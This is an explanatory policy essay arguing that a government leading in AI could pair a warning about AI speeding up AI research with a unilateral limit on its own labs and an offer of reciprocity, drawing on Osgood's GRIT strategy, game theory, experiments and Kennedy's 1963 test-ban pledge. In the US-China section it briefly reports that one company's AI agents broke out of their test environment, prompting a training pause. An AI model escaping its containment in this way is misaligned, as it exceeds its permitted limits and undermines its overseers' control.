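# Pairing a Warning about AI Acceleration with Unilateral Restraint and an Offer of Reciprocity

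## What is being proposed, and why not simply issue a warning?

A government that leads in artificial intelligence may learn from its own laboratories that AI systems now do much of AI research, and that progress is speeding up as a result. It can then say nothing to a rival state, issue a warning, or combine the warning in one statement with a limit on its own AI development and an invitation to the rival to match that limit. The last option borrows from graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), a Cold War strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out in 1962, in which one side announces small concessions and enlarges them as the other side reciprocates. It also borrows from President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

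### What the government would disclose

AI acceleration means that AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers define this second term differently. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they write that nobody has built one. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applied the term to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. A government that announced "recursive self-improvement has begun" could mean either,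 so it would do better to publish measurements.

The best public measurements come from the AI companies themselves. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. At OpenAI, until June, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August,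 the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

An agent's running time is an imperfect measure of useful research. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic tried to measure judgement directly by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing a model the work up to that point, and asking it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. AI systems therefore do most of the execution at these companies but make few of the decisions about what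 to do. Both companies also expect bottlenecks, such as human code review and the supply of computing power, to keep the overall pace below what one would infer from the individual numbers. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the size of the effect is still a guess.

A rival government can already read all of this. An official disclosure would confirm it and reveal whatever the laboratories have shown their own government but not the public.

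### Why a bare warning is ambiguous

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response, even if neither wants a fight. For example, one country expands its AI programme because it fears falling behind. The other sees the expansion but cannot inspect the motives behind it, so it speeds up its own work, which gives the first country more reason to be afraid.

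AI acceleration makes this worse, because a small lead might compound into a large one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how foreign governments might conclude that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way by every instrument of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but their argument depends only on a rival believing in it. A frightened government might attack to prevent it, or take reckless shortcuts in its own AI work to keep up. Some analysts cited by Patell and Guest think preventive conflict is likely, and others think it improbable.

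Suppose a government in this position sends a one-line message saying that its AI has begun to speed up its AI research and that this is dangerous. The sender means it as a warning, but officials on the other side could also read it as a boast, because it implies that the sender's lead is about to grow, or as a trick to make them slow down while the sender carries on. They can't tell from the message alone which reading is right.

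Amodei's September essay faced this problem even among people who share his country and language. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted for the sake of argument that the concern was genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself mentions that earlier warnings had drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture (seeking rules that favor his own firm).

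A reader in Beijing would have more reason to be suspicious. Amodei argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping development. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing the United States' lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for coordination with China on safety and, in the same sentence, for "holding the line on export controls". Americans distrust Chinese statements too. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that China has shown some interest in safeguards, "but largely to dull the U.S. edge".

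A bare warning could also do damage even if the rival believed it. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as aiming to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work. If Chan is right, an American message that automated research is effective and fast would alert Beijing to a race it has not fully entered and give it a reason to do so.

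If the leader slowed down without announcing it, hardly anyone would notice. Favaro and Clark observe that training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The absence of a training run is just as hard to see. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's own records, the company moved its most capable class of models, called Astra, into higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers gave most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed. A foreign intelligence service watching the company's electricity use would probably have concluded that nothing had happened. If it had noticed a dip, it could as easily have blamed broken equipment as caution.

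### What the announcement would contain

The proposal therefore pairs the warning with an action. The government would make one public statement containing a disclosure, an opening step and a reciprocity offer. In the disclosure, it explains what share of the research AI systems do, how quickly that share is growing, and why it finds this dangerous. The opening step is the first limit the government places on its own side. This is a form of unilateral restraint because the government adopts the limit before the rival has agreed to anything. In the reciprocity offer, the government says what it will do next if the rival takes a matching step.

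Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November 2026 before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a government immediately imposed a 30-day wait on every laboratory in its territory. It could offer to extend the wait to 60 days if the rival imposed 30 and let outsiders check compliance, and say that the rule would lapse after six months without an answer.

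Each part of the proposal makes up for a weakness in the others. If the government slowed its laboratories without explaining why, the rival would have to guess the reason. If it made the disclosure and the offer without taking a first step itself, it would only be adding a request to a warning, and the rival would have to move first. If it limited itself without saying what it wanted in return, the rival could take advantage of the delay and would not know what response would count as reciprocating.

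The announcement is an opening step that needs nobody else's consent, can take effect the same day, and might lead to negotiations. A treaty binds nobody until the parties have agreed on its terms, and the terms Favaro and Clark set for an AI agreement are demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The inspection systems behind nuclear treaties took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark do not expect there to be that much time for AI.

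The announcer promises a partial limit on AI development rather than a permanent stop. The limit has an end date or a condition attached, and development continues within it. Amodei, who defends pacing, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The offer is also not an ultimatum, because the announcer doesn't threaten to punish a refusal. If the rival declines, the announcer goes back to what it was doing before.

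Favaro and Clark raise a serious objection to the proposal. They write that a single laboratory could pause tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who is in front and would not start the wider deliberation they find missing. The reciprocity offer is an attempt to start it. Whether it can do so before the leader loses its place depends on how far ahead the leader is. A government that limits all of its laboratories together at least avoids shifting the lead from one of them to another.

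The word "restraint" has two uses in this literature. Patell and Guest mean restraint in *using* AI, with the United States committing itself not to threaten the survival of other states, even if it came to possess systems that made this easy. They expressly set aside the option of not developing such systems, whereas the proposal here concerns restraint in *developing* AI. A country can practise either one alone. It could race ahead while promising never to use the result against anyone, or slow down and promise nothing about use. A promise about use is attractive because it doesn't slow the leader down. But the leader would have to keep the promise later, when it was far stronger and perhaps under different officials, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that rivals have reason to doubt it. A limit on development means giving up some of the lead, but it applies now, while the rival can still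 respond if the leader breaks it.

### The United States and China

The main rivals are the United States and China, and estimates of the gap between them vary with the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chan puts the lag at "several months or more". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months, as Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

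Other sources report that the gap has almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls it "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These reports measure the gap in test scores, while Epoch AI measures it in months, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. Epoch AI also compared the best models that anyone can download with the best that companies keep closed, and found an average gap in 2026 of eight points on its index, or four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on that index, so eight points is around 5%.

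Seven months, give or take several, seems a reasonable estimate of the raw lead, meaning how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. This differs from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that time is harder to estimate because it depends on forecasts of computing power, talent and the help that AI itself gives.

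During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit both sides to talks but set no limit on development. Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). A few days after the visit, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police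 yourselves."

Most announcements of restraint have so far come from companies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke out of their test environment. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until there are shared safety standards across the industry. Amodei's September essay is closest in form to the proposal. In it, he warned of acceleration, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside testers with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company), and called on governments to make the other leading companies do the same.

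But companies can withdraw such commitments. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had already walked back an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Companies also compete with others in their own country. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. A government can solve this domestic problem by binding all its companies at once, but it cannot bind another state's laboratories and can only offer reciprocity if they show restraint.

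## How is graduated reciprocation supposed to work, and what have experiments shown?

Osgood devised GRIT for two governments that cannot bind each other and do not trust each other enough to sign a treaty. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine that quoted his rules from the 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, describes a waiting game in which each side tries to force the other to make concessions while doing nothing itself. Osgood proposed that one side move first, in a way that made it easy for the other to respond and risked little if it did not.

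### An arms race in reverse

Osgood, then at the University of Illinois, noticed that an arms race is already a form of reciprocity, since each side responds to the other's missiles with its own even though no agreement requires it. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard, that this pattern gave some grounds for hope, because the great powers had built systems geared toward response, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). If a threatening move reliably brings a threatening reply, a reassuring move might bring a reassuring one, and the two sides could de-escalate the same way they had escalated, in what he called "an arms race in reverse".

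The analogy is imperfect because threats prompt a response more or less automatically, while concessions do not. Ignoring a rival's new missiles puts a government in danger, but ignoring a concession doesn't, and may even benefit it. Most of Osgood's rules make sense as ways to encourage a response to concessions, by making a friendly step either harder to dismiss or less rewarding to exploit.

### The rules and the reasons for them

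The initiator publicly announces each step before taking it and says that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, so the rival doesn't have to guess at its motives. The American Conservative's *How Trump Can Break the Iran Logjam*, which recommends GRIT for American policy toward Iran, explains why Osgood wanted an interval between the announcement and the act. The interval gives officials in the rival government time to consider a reply, and gives those who favour one, along with outside mediators, time to press for it. The rival also sees the initiator keep its word when it takes the step on the promised date.

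Osgood wanted the field, place and timing of a step to be unpredictable until the announcement, because a rival that knew what was coming could prepare to exploit it or to dismiss it as propaganda.

The announcement also includes an explicit invitation to reciprocate "in some form". Osgood did not ask the rival to copy the step exactly, so each country can respond in a way that suits its circumstances. For example, a Chinese laboratory short of computing power might find it easier to admit inspectors than to delay its next model for as long as an American laboratory does.

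The initiator then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has answered. If it waited for a promise, it would be making an ordinary bargaining offer, and each side would again be waiting for the other to act.

No step may cripple the initiator's ability to resist aggression. This protects the initiator if the rival exploits the step, and it lets the initiator retaliate in proportion without abandoning the policy. But The American Conservative points out that a concession must also be large enough to show an earnest desire for peace, and the two requirements conflict. Osgood seems to have grown more worried about exploitation over time. According to Sarah Bidgood, an arms control researcher, the longer list of ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. A country that leads in AI by several months has less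 margin for small concessions than a nuclear power with thousands of warheads had.

Osgood wanted the steps to vary in field and place, and listed cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal measures alongside disarmament. An initiator that made every concession in one field would weaken itself there, and the rival might suspect that the initiator had chosen the only field in which it had nothing to lose. A government that limited only its AI laboratories would break this rule unless it also took steps in other fields, such as a scientific exchange or a trade measure.

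The initiator persists for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't answer at once or things go wrong elsewhere in the world. Officials on the other side will probably take the first step for a trick, so Osgood thought an American president should be willing to make a second concession even if the first went unanswered. He also insisted that the initiator be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence and respond to it as one, leaving the Cold War worse than before.

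Finally, the initiator takes riskier steps only as the rival responds. If the rival stays silent, the initiator persists with steps of about the same small size. Once the rival reciprocates, the initiator chooses a larger step from a list it has prepared in advance and ranked by risk.

Bidgood mentions an objection to this last rule by another scholar, Wheeler. Nothing in GRIT guarantees that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round as the stakes rise. A rival could reciprocate small steps to draw out a large one. GRIT's main protection against this is that the initiator decides how fast the steps grow, but the initiator will eventually have to take a step that would harm it if the rival cheated.

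The AI proposal is more cautious than Osgood's strategy in that its restraint can expire. In the example given earlier, a 30-day wait on every laboratory would lapse after six months without an answer, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to continue even without one. Scholars have disagreed about how conditional an initiative can be and still count as GRIT. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, cites George's view that the 1985 Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests was too conditional to qualify. An expiry date limits what the initiator can lose, but a rival who knows the date can wait until the restraint ends.

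### Six rounds of a repeated game

A simple game shows what these rules add to plain reciprocity. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator gets none. Defecting always earns a player one point more, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated version, they play many rounds without knowing which will be the last, and can react to earlier rounds.

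The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in 1984. A player who follows it never defects first, responds to a defection immediately, forgives as soon as the other cooperates, and is easy to understand.

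Suppose, however, that the game starts in the middle of a quarrel, and both players defected in the round before the table's first. The table lists the initiator's points first and the rival's second. In the last column, the initiator takes two steps that the rival doesn't answer, then gives up.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | GRIT against tit-for-tat | GRIT against a rival who always defects |
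|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Total | 6, 6 | 15, 19 | 4, 12 |

Once two tit-for-tat players are both defecting, they never return to cooperation, because each keeps copying the other's last defection. Each would cooperate if the other did so first.

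A player using GRIT breaks the pattern by cooperating in round 1, but gets nothing that round because the rival copies the earlier defection. In round 2 the rival copies the cooperative move, and from then on both cooperate. The GRIT player ends with 15 points instead of 6.

This works only because the initiator persists in round 2. If it made one friendly move and then returned to tit-for-tat, it would copy the rival's defection in round 2 while the rival copied its cooperation. The two would keep taking turns exploiting each other and finish with 12 points each, which is better than deadlock but involves little trust.

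If the rival never cooperates, an initiator that gives up after two attempts finishes with 4 points, two fewer than if it had done nothing. If it persisted through all six rounds, it would finish with none and the rival with 24. With these payoffs, an initiator that stops after two unanswered attempts gains 9 points if the rival is playing tit-for-tat and loses 2 if the rival never cooperates. It should therefore try if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the rival is playing tit-for-tat.

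Smaller steps lower that threshold. In the payoffs above, a player who cooperates fully loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Suppose players can also cooperate partially, with the loss and the gain reduced in proportion. The initiator begins at one fifth of full cooperation, stays there for a second round, and then rises by a fifth each round as the rival copies its previous level. After six rounds it has 9.4 points, well short of 15. But it now loses only 0.4 of a point if its first two steps go unanswered, so it needs only about an 11% chance that the rival will respond. The rival doesn't have to match each step fully, because the initiator comes out ahead over time as long as the rival returns more than a third of what it receives.

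These figures depend on the payoffs, and the game differs from a race in at least one way that favors GRIT, since its players care only about their own points. In the second column, the rival gains four points on the initiator in round 1 and keeps that lead. Trading partners might not mind this, but a government that cares mainly about staying ahead would. The game also resets after each round, so a player who loses one can play the next on equal terms, whereas a leader in AI who gave up several months might not regain them.

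Schneider and colleagues summarise three conditions from Downs and Rocke under which large cooperative gestures are likely to succeed. The opponent must be unlikely to have deadlock preferences, which means preferring mutual defection to mutual cooperation. There must be little noise, so that the opponent can recognise the gesture. The leader making the gesture must take a long view. If the Chinese government preferred an unrestricted AI race to mutual limits, an American initiator would get the result in the last column of the table, however well it designed its announcement.

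Tit-for-tat also works poorly when there is noise. If one player mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the two can keep retaliating over a defection that never happened. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by Bendor and two collaborators as support for generous strategies over strict matching in such conditions. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a formal study of cooperation between rivals who disagree about their own history, points out that the basic model in which tit-for-tat did so well contains no uncertainty, and that later models usually assume both players know what happened. In real conflicts, each side often thinks the other started it, so each waits for an apology and sees compromise as giving in to a bully. An initiator who follows GRIT can make a first move without settling who was to blame.

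### Laboratory tests

Psychologists began to test these ideas by having people play the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds each against what they were meant to think was a single person. The opponent followed one of four programs:

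- In the GRIT program, it made a general statement of its intentions, announced specific moves, and retaliated to some extent when the subject exploited it.
- In the competitive program, it used announcements to deceive.
- In the tit-for-tat program, it copied the subject's moves and said nothing.
- In the control program, it cooperated half of the time.

The GRIT program brought more cooperation than any of the other three, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is useful because governments decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals in how they try to influence others. In the last ten rounds, the opponent cooperated every time under all four programs, without announcing it, and the differences between the programs disappeared toward the end. GRIT's advantage therefore lay in getting cooperation started, whether the other subjects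 caught up or those who had faced GRIT became less cooperative once the announcements stopped.

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) tested whether the strategy works on naturally competitive people. They classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors. The simulated opponent cooperated half of the time for the first ten of 30 rounds. For the next ten, it followed GRIT, followed tit-for-tat, or cooperated every time. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, even though the competitors saw people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. One might expect a suspicious government to have roughly the same outlook as the competitors.

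The failure of constant cooperation is the most relevant result for a country considering restraint. The opponent in that condition was as generous as possible, and it got no cooperative response in those ten rounds. People may have taken its behaviour for foolishness or an opportunity. A leader that slowed its laboratories without explaining why would be in a similar position.

It is harder to say which part of GRIT makes it effective. In the 1978 experiment, the GRIT player made a general declaration, announced its moves honestly and retaliated when exploited, while the tit-for-tat player was silent. No opponent combined tit-for-tat with honest announcements, so the experiment cannot show whether GRIT's advantage came from its pattern of moves or from communication. If Lindskold and Collins divided their subjects evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each program, which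 would be too few to separate these effects even with such an opponent.

In one experiment, 120 subjects chose among six levels of cooperation on each move and faced either GRIT or a mixture of GRIT and tit-for-tat, with varying amounts of communication. Adding tit-for-tat brought no advantage over GRIT alone. In another experiment, on restoring cooperation after a breach, apologies and simple explanations helped somewhat, but tangible amends helped significantly more. This supports combining a warning with an act, though an apology for cheating is not quite the same as a warning about AI.

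The evidence on retaliation is mixed. In one experiment, a simulated opponent answered a penalty from the subject with an equal penalty, a disproportionate one or none, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had met equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had met disproportionate retaliation. This difference faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when subjects took advantage of its promises. But an opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. Osgood's rule about keeping the capacity to retaliate may matter more for protecting the initiator than for persuading the other side.

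Some researchers tried to make the game more like an arms race. Players in an extended version from the 1960s could choose among 21 degrees of cooperation, and experimenters could add inspections and missiles for players to convert. Most pairs settled into steady cooperation or steady conflict, with some in between. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), a player could ask to inspect the other's weapons before the move that decided the payoffs, and the other could refuse. Players in some conditions could also launch a surprise attack that ended the game. Pilisuk was interested in how players used inspections to communicate their intentions. A refusal can be as informative as an inspection, which suggests that an initiator might learn something by asking for access even when it expects a refusal.

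These experiments may be a poor guide to how states behave, because the subjects were people playing for small stakes in a psychology laboratory. They have no parliament, generals or allies to reassure. They can see the payoffs and every move, and they lose only a few points for a mistake. The experimenters also programmed the opponent to be sincere in the GRIT condition, so subjects were right to trust it, whereas Beijing would have to work out whether Washington was sincere. At best, the experiments show that distrustful people can respond to this pattern of words and acts when they ignore other patterns, but not how often governments would respond to it.

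Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, compared the experiments with studies of real states. Both found that general reciprocity, together with unilateral cooperative initiatives to break deadlocks, usually gained an adversary's cooperation. This strategy is closer to the whole of GRIT than to its first step alone, because the initiator also responds in kind to hostile acts. The agreement between the experiments and the studies of states is weak evidence if the latter are poorly done.

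### What the record of states adds

Political scientists study reciprocity between governments with event data. Human coders or, more recently, computer programs go through press reports and score each action of one state toward another by how friendly or hostile it was. Researchers then add up the scores by week or month, so a summit raises the total and an expulsion of diplomats lowers it. With a long enough series, they can test whether one state's behaviour in a given month depends on what the other did the month before, after accounting for the first state's own past behaviour.

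*Three-Way Street*, by the political scientists Goldstein and Freeman (1990), did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onward. It found that the three powers responded to one another in kind, and that their relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". It also examined six initiatives, including the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's overture at Bandung in 1955, Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's testing moratorium in 1985. A follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991), described the behaviour of all three as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine.

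A government that mostly repeats what it did last month will be slow to respond to anything, and a single gesture can go unnoticed. This is a better argument for persistence in GRIT than any laboratory result, because laboratory subjects could change course within one move.

Goldstein and Freeman also used their estimates to simulate how well different strategies would do. According to Schneider and colleagues, the best was a progressive version of GRIT, in which the initiator steadily increases its cooperation. An extended version produced a trend toward cooperation that lasted as long as the initiator kept up its unilateral measures. Schneider and colleagues call the first result unsurprising. If the estimates imply that states return part of the cooperation they receive, a strategy that offers more will get more back. The simulation assumes that a rival would respond to a deliberate campaign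 as it had to ordinary diplomacy. Osgood would have expected a stronger response to an announced policy, while a sceptic would expect the rival to exploit it.

Schneider and colleagues put GRIT to a stricter test. They extended one of the standard event datasets to the end of 1989, which gave them 504 months of relations between the superpowers, and compared three explanations for the improvement in Soviet behaviour toward the United States: Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, his unilateral initiatives, and American pressure under President Reagan. Gorbachev's arrival coincided with an abrupt and lasting shift of about 35 points on their monthly index, which ranged from below −400 to above 100 over the Cold War. The months in which the Soviet Union announced a major unilateral step showed no significant effect, either alone or on top of the change of leader. The researchers also could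 not show that American pressure had caused the improvement.

The finding that Soviet initiatives had no separate effect on Soviet behaviour doesn't settle whether GRIT works, because Osgood's claim is about whether the United States became more cooperative in response to Soviet steps. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge that their coding scheme may give too little weight to tacit bargaining, and that the United States had rejected some of the initiatives, including the test moratorium, which led Soviet leaders to accuse it of inflexibility. They conclude that the initiatives were too weak to stand out from ordinary tit-for-tat, which suggests that a government planning an opening step should avoid making it too small.

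Their figures for ordinary reciprocity are more informative. Over the whole period, in months when American behaviour was one point friendlier, Soviet behaviour was about a quarter of a point friendlier. The link varied greatly between presidencies. It was 0.56 under Truman and 0.46 under Reagan, but only 0.03 under Johnson, indistinguishable from zero. Same-month figures can't show who was responding to whom, and some outside event may have influenced both sides. Still, they suggest that reciprocity between great powers is partial and varies with circumstances, so an initiator would be unwise to count on a fixed response.

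Studies of other conflicts have found reciprocity too. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* covers 12 pairs of states and reports reciprocity in nearly all of those in sustained conflict. Bownds (2018), in *Demonstrating reciprocity on a global scale*, reports on work by Frank and colleagues, who call their findings the strongest evidence so far that reciprocity is a widespread route to international cooperation.

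One exception comes from the Bosnian war, where Joshua Goldstein and colleagues found that Serb forces became more cooperative toward Bosnia after NATO punished them. A defender of GRIT could reply that the punishment came from a third party in the middle of a war, far from the situation Osgood had in mind. Even so, the case contradicts the simple idea that friendliness and hostility are always returned in kind.

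The event data partly resolve the doubt about laboratory subjects. Governments with parliaments, generals and nuclear weapons also tend to reply in kind, so the tendency that GRIT relies on exists outside the laboratory. The data are much weaker evidence on whether a deliberate first concession can break a deadlock, because reciprocity can sustain hostility just as well as cooperation. Answering that question requires looking at particular initiatives, and there are few of them. The most famous, Kennedy's steps in 1963, is itself open to dispute. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought those steps succeeded because the Soviet Union reciprocated them in proportion, at least for a while.

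### Would the United States and China reciprocate?

The older evidence on the United States and China is encouraging but thin. Langlois and Langlois (1999), in *Behavioral Issues of Rationality in International Interaction*, used event data on American relations with China and the Soviet Union and found that the states reacted to each other's past moves in a way compatible with rational play in a repeated game. But the study covers an earlier period, when China was much weaker.

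More recent evidence comes from the tariff war between the United States and China. Researchers ran parallel survey experiments in both countries, randomly varying which government cut its tariffs first and whether the other responded with an equal, larger or smaller cut, or none at all. When the other country had moved first, both publics preferred to reciprocate. Depending on the form of the response, 67% to 72% of Americans and 77% to 84% of Chinese respondents approved. But respondents were judging hypothetical tariffs and faced no consequences for their answers, and neither government has to follow public opinion on AI. A government can also restore a tariff the next day if the other side cheats, whereas it may not be able to recover a lost lead in AI.

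Carla Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, recommends a process very close to GRIT for the two countries. Each would begin with politically easy unilateral steps, many of which need little more than a statement by its leader, and the stronger party would typically go first. She rates an agreement on military uses of AI as politically difficult for Washington, which would face accusations of going soft on Xi. By her account, the United States and China lack several conditions that helped the United States and the Soviet Union: strategic parity, a shared scare like the Cuban missile crisis, and a common adversary. She also thinks Beijing may hesitate to commit to a process that a sudden change in American policy could undo. This is an argument for an opening step that is hard to abandon quietly.

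In the tariff experiments, approval fell sharply in both countries when the respondents' own government had moved first and the other side gave back less than it had received. An American government should consider this result before it writes its invitation. Chinese laboratories have less computing power and fewer frontier models to hold back, so an honest Chinese response to an American limit might well look small to American voters. Osgood's willingness to accept reciprocation "in some form" would help the two governments find a workable exchange, but the American government would also have to persuade its own public that the exchange was fair.

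## Did Kennedy's 1963 announcement bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty?

The most famous case for GRIT began on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy made his conditional pledge on atmospheric tests in a speech. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and Kennedy said in the same speech that they had already agreed to meet in Moscow, so the timing alone does not show that the announcement caused the treaty.

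### From the last atmospheric tests to the Senate vote

A three-year moratorium on testing collapsed in 1961, and the two superpowers held more than 200 tests before the end of 1962. The last American atmospheric series ran from 25 April to 3 November of that year. During that series, on 27 August, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered the Soviet Union a choice between a treaty banning all tests, with international inspection, and one banning all except underground tests, without inspection. The Soviet Union accepted neither, but according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the second draft became the 1963 treaty after two changes.

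In the messages that ended the Cuban missile crisis in late October, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of returning to arms control. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter from shortly before Christmas in which Khrushchev told Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all". Khrushchev was ready to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Kennedy wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered two to four. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, and the conversations had taken place without an interpreter. The gap had narrowed to three against seven by March 1963, according to a letter from Macmillan summarised in the U.S. State Department's *267. Editorial Note*, but the deadlock remained.

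The dispute was over underground tests, because instruments abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans overestimated this difficulty. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that US Air Force analysts had put the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union far too high, and that the work was so secret that no one noticed the error for years.

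In mid-April, Kennedy and Macmillan tried a new approach, proposing in a joint letter that senior representatives go to Moscow. Rusk passed on the letter in *276. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In *274. Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1963) had also suggested sending a personal envoy. On 30 April Khrushchev accepted the envoy and proposed 10 to 12 June.

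Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, shows that the idea of a unilateral pledge also predated Kennedy's announcement. On 30 May, eleven days before Kennedy made his pledge, an MP asked Macmillan whether Britain and the United States might declare that they would not resume atmospheric tests. Macmillan replied that he and Kennedy had often discussed it, but that it would be much better to wait for an agreement.

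Kennedy made the announcement in a speech at American University in Washington. According to CFR's *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech and the Push to Limit*, he and his speechwriter kept the text from the State Department and the Pentagon until the last moment, in case officials there tried to stop it. He spent most of the speech asking Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. Near the end, he announced the Moscow talks and then pledged that the United States "does not propose to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere ..." (Kennedy, 1963, *American University Commencement*). He said the declaration was no substitute for a treaty but hoped it would help to achieve one.

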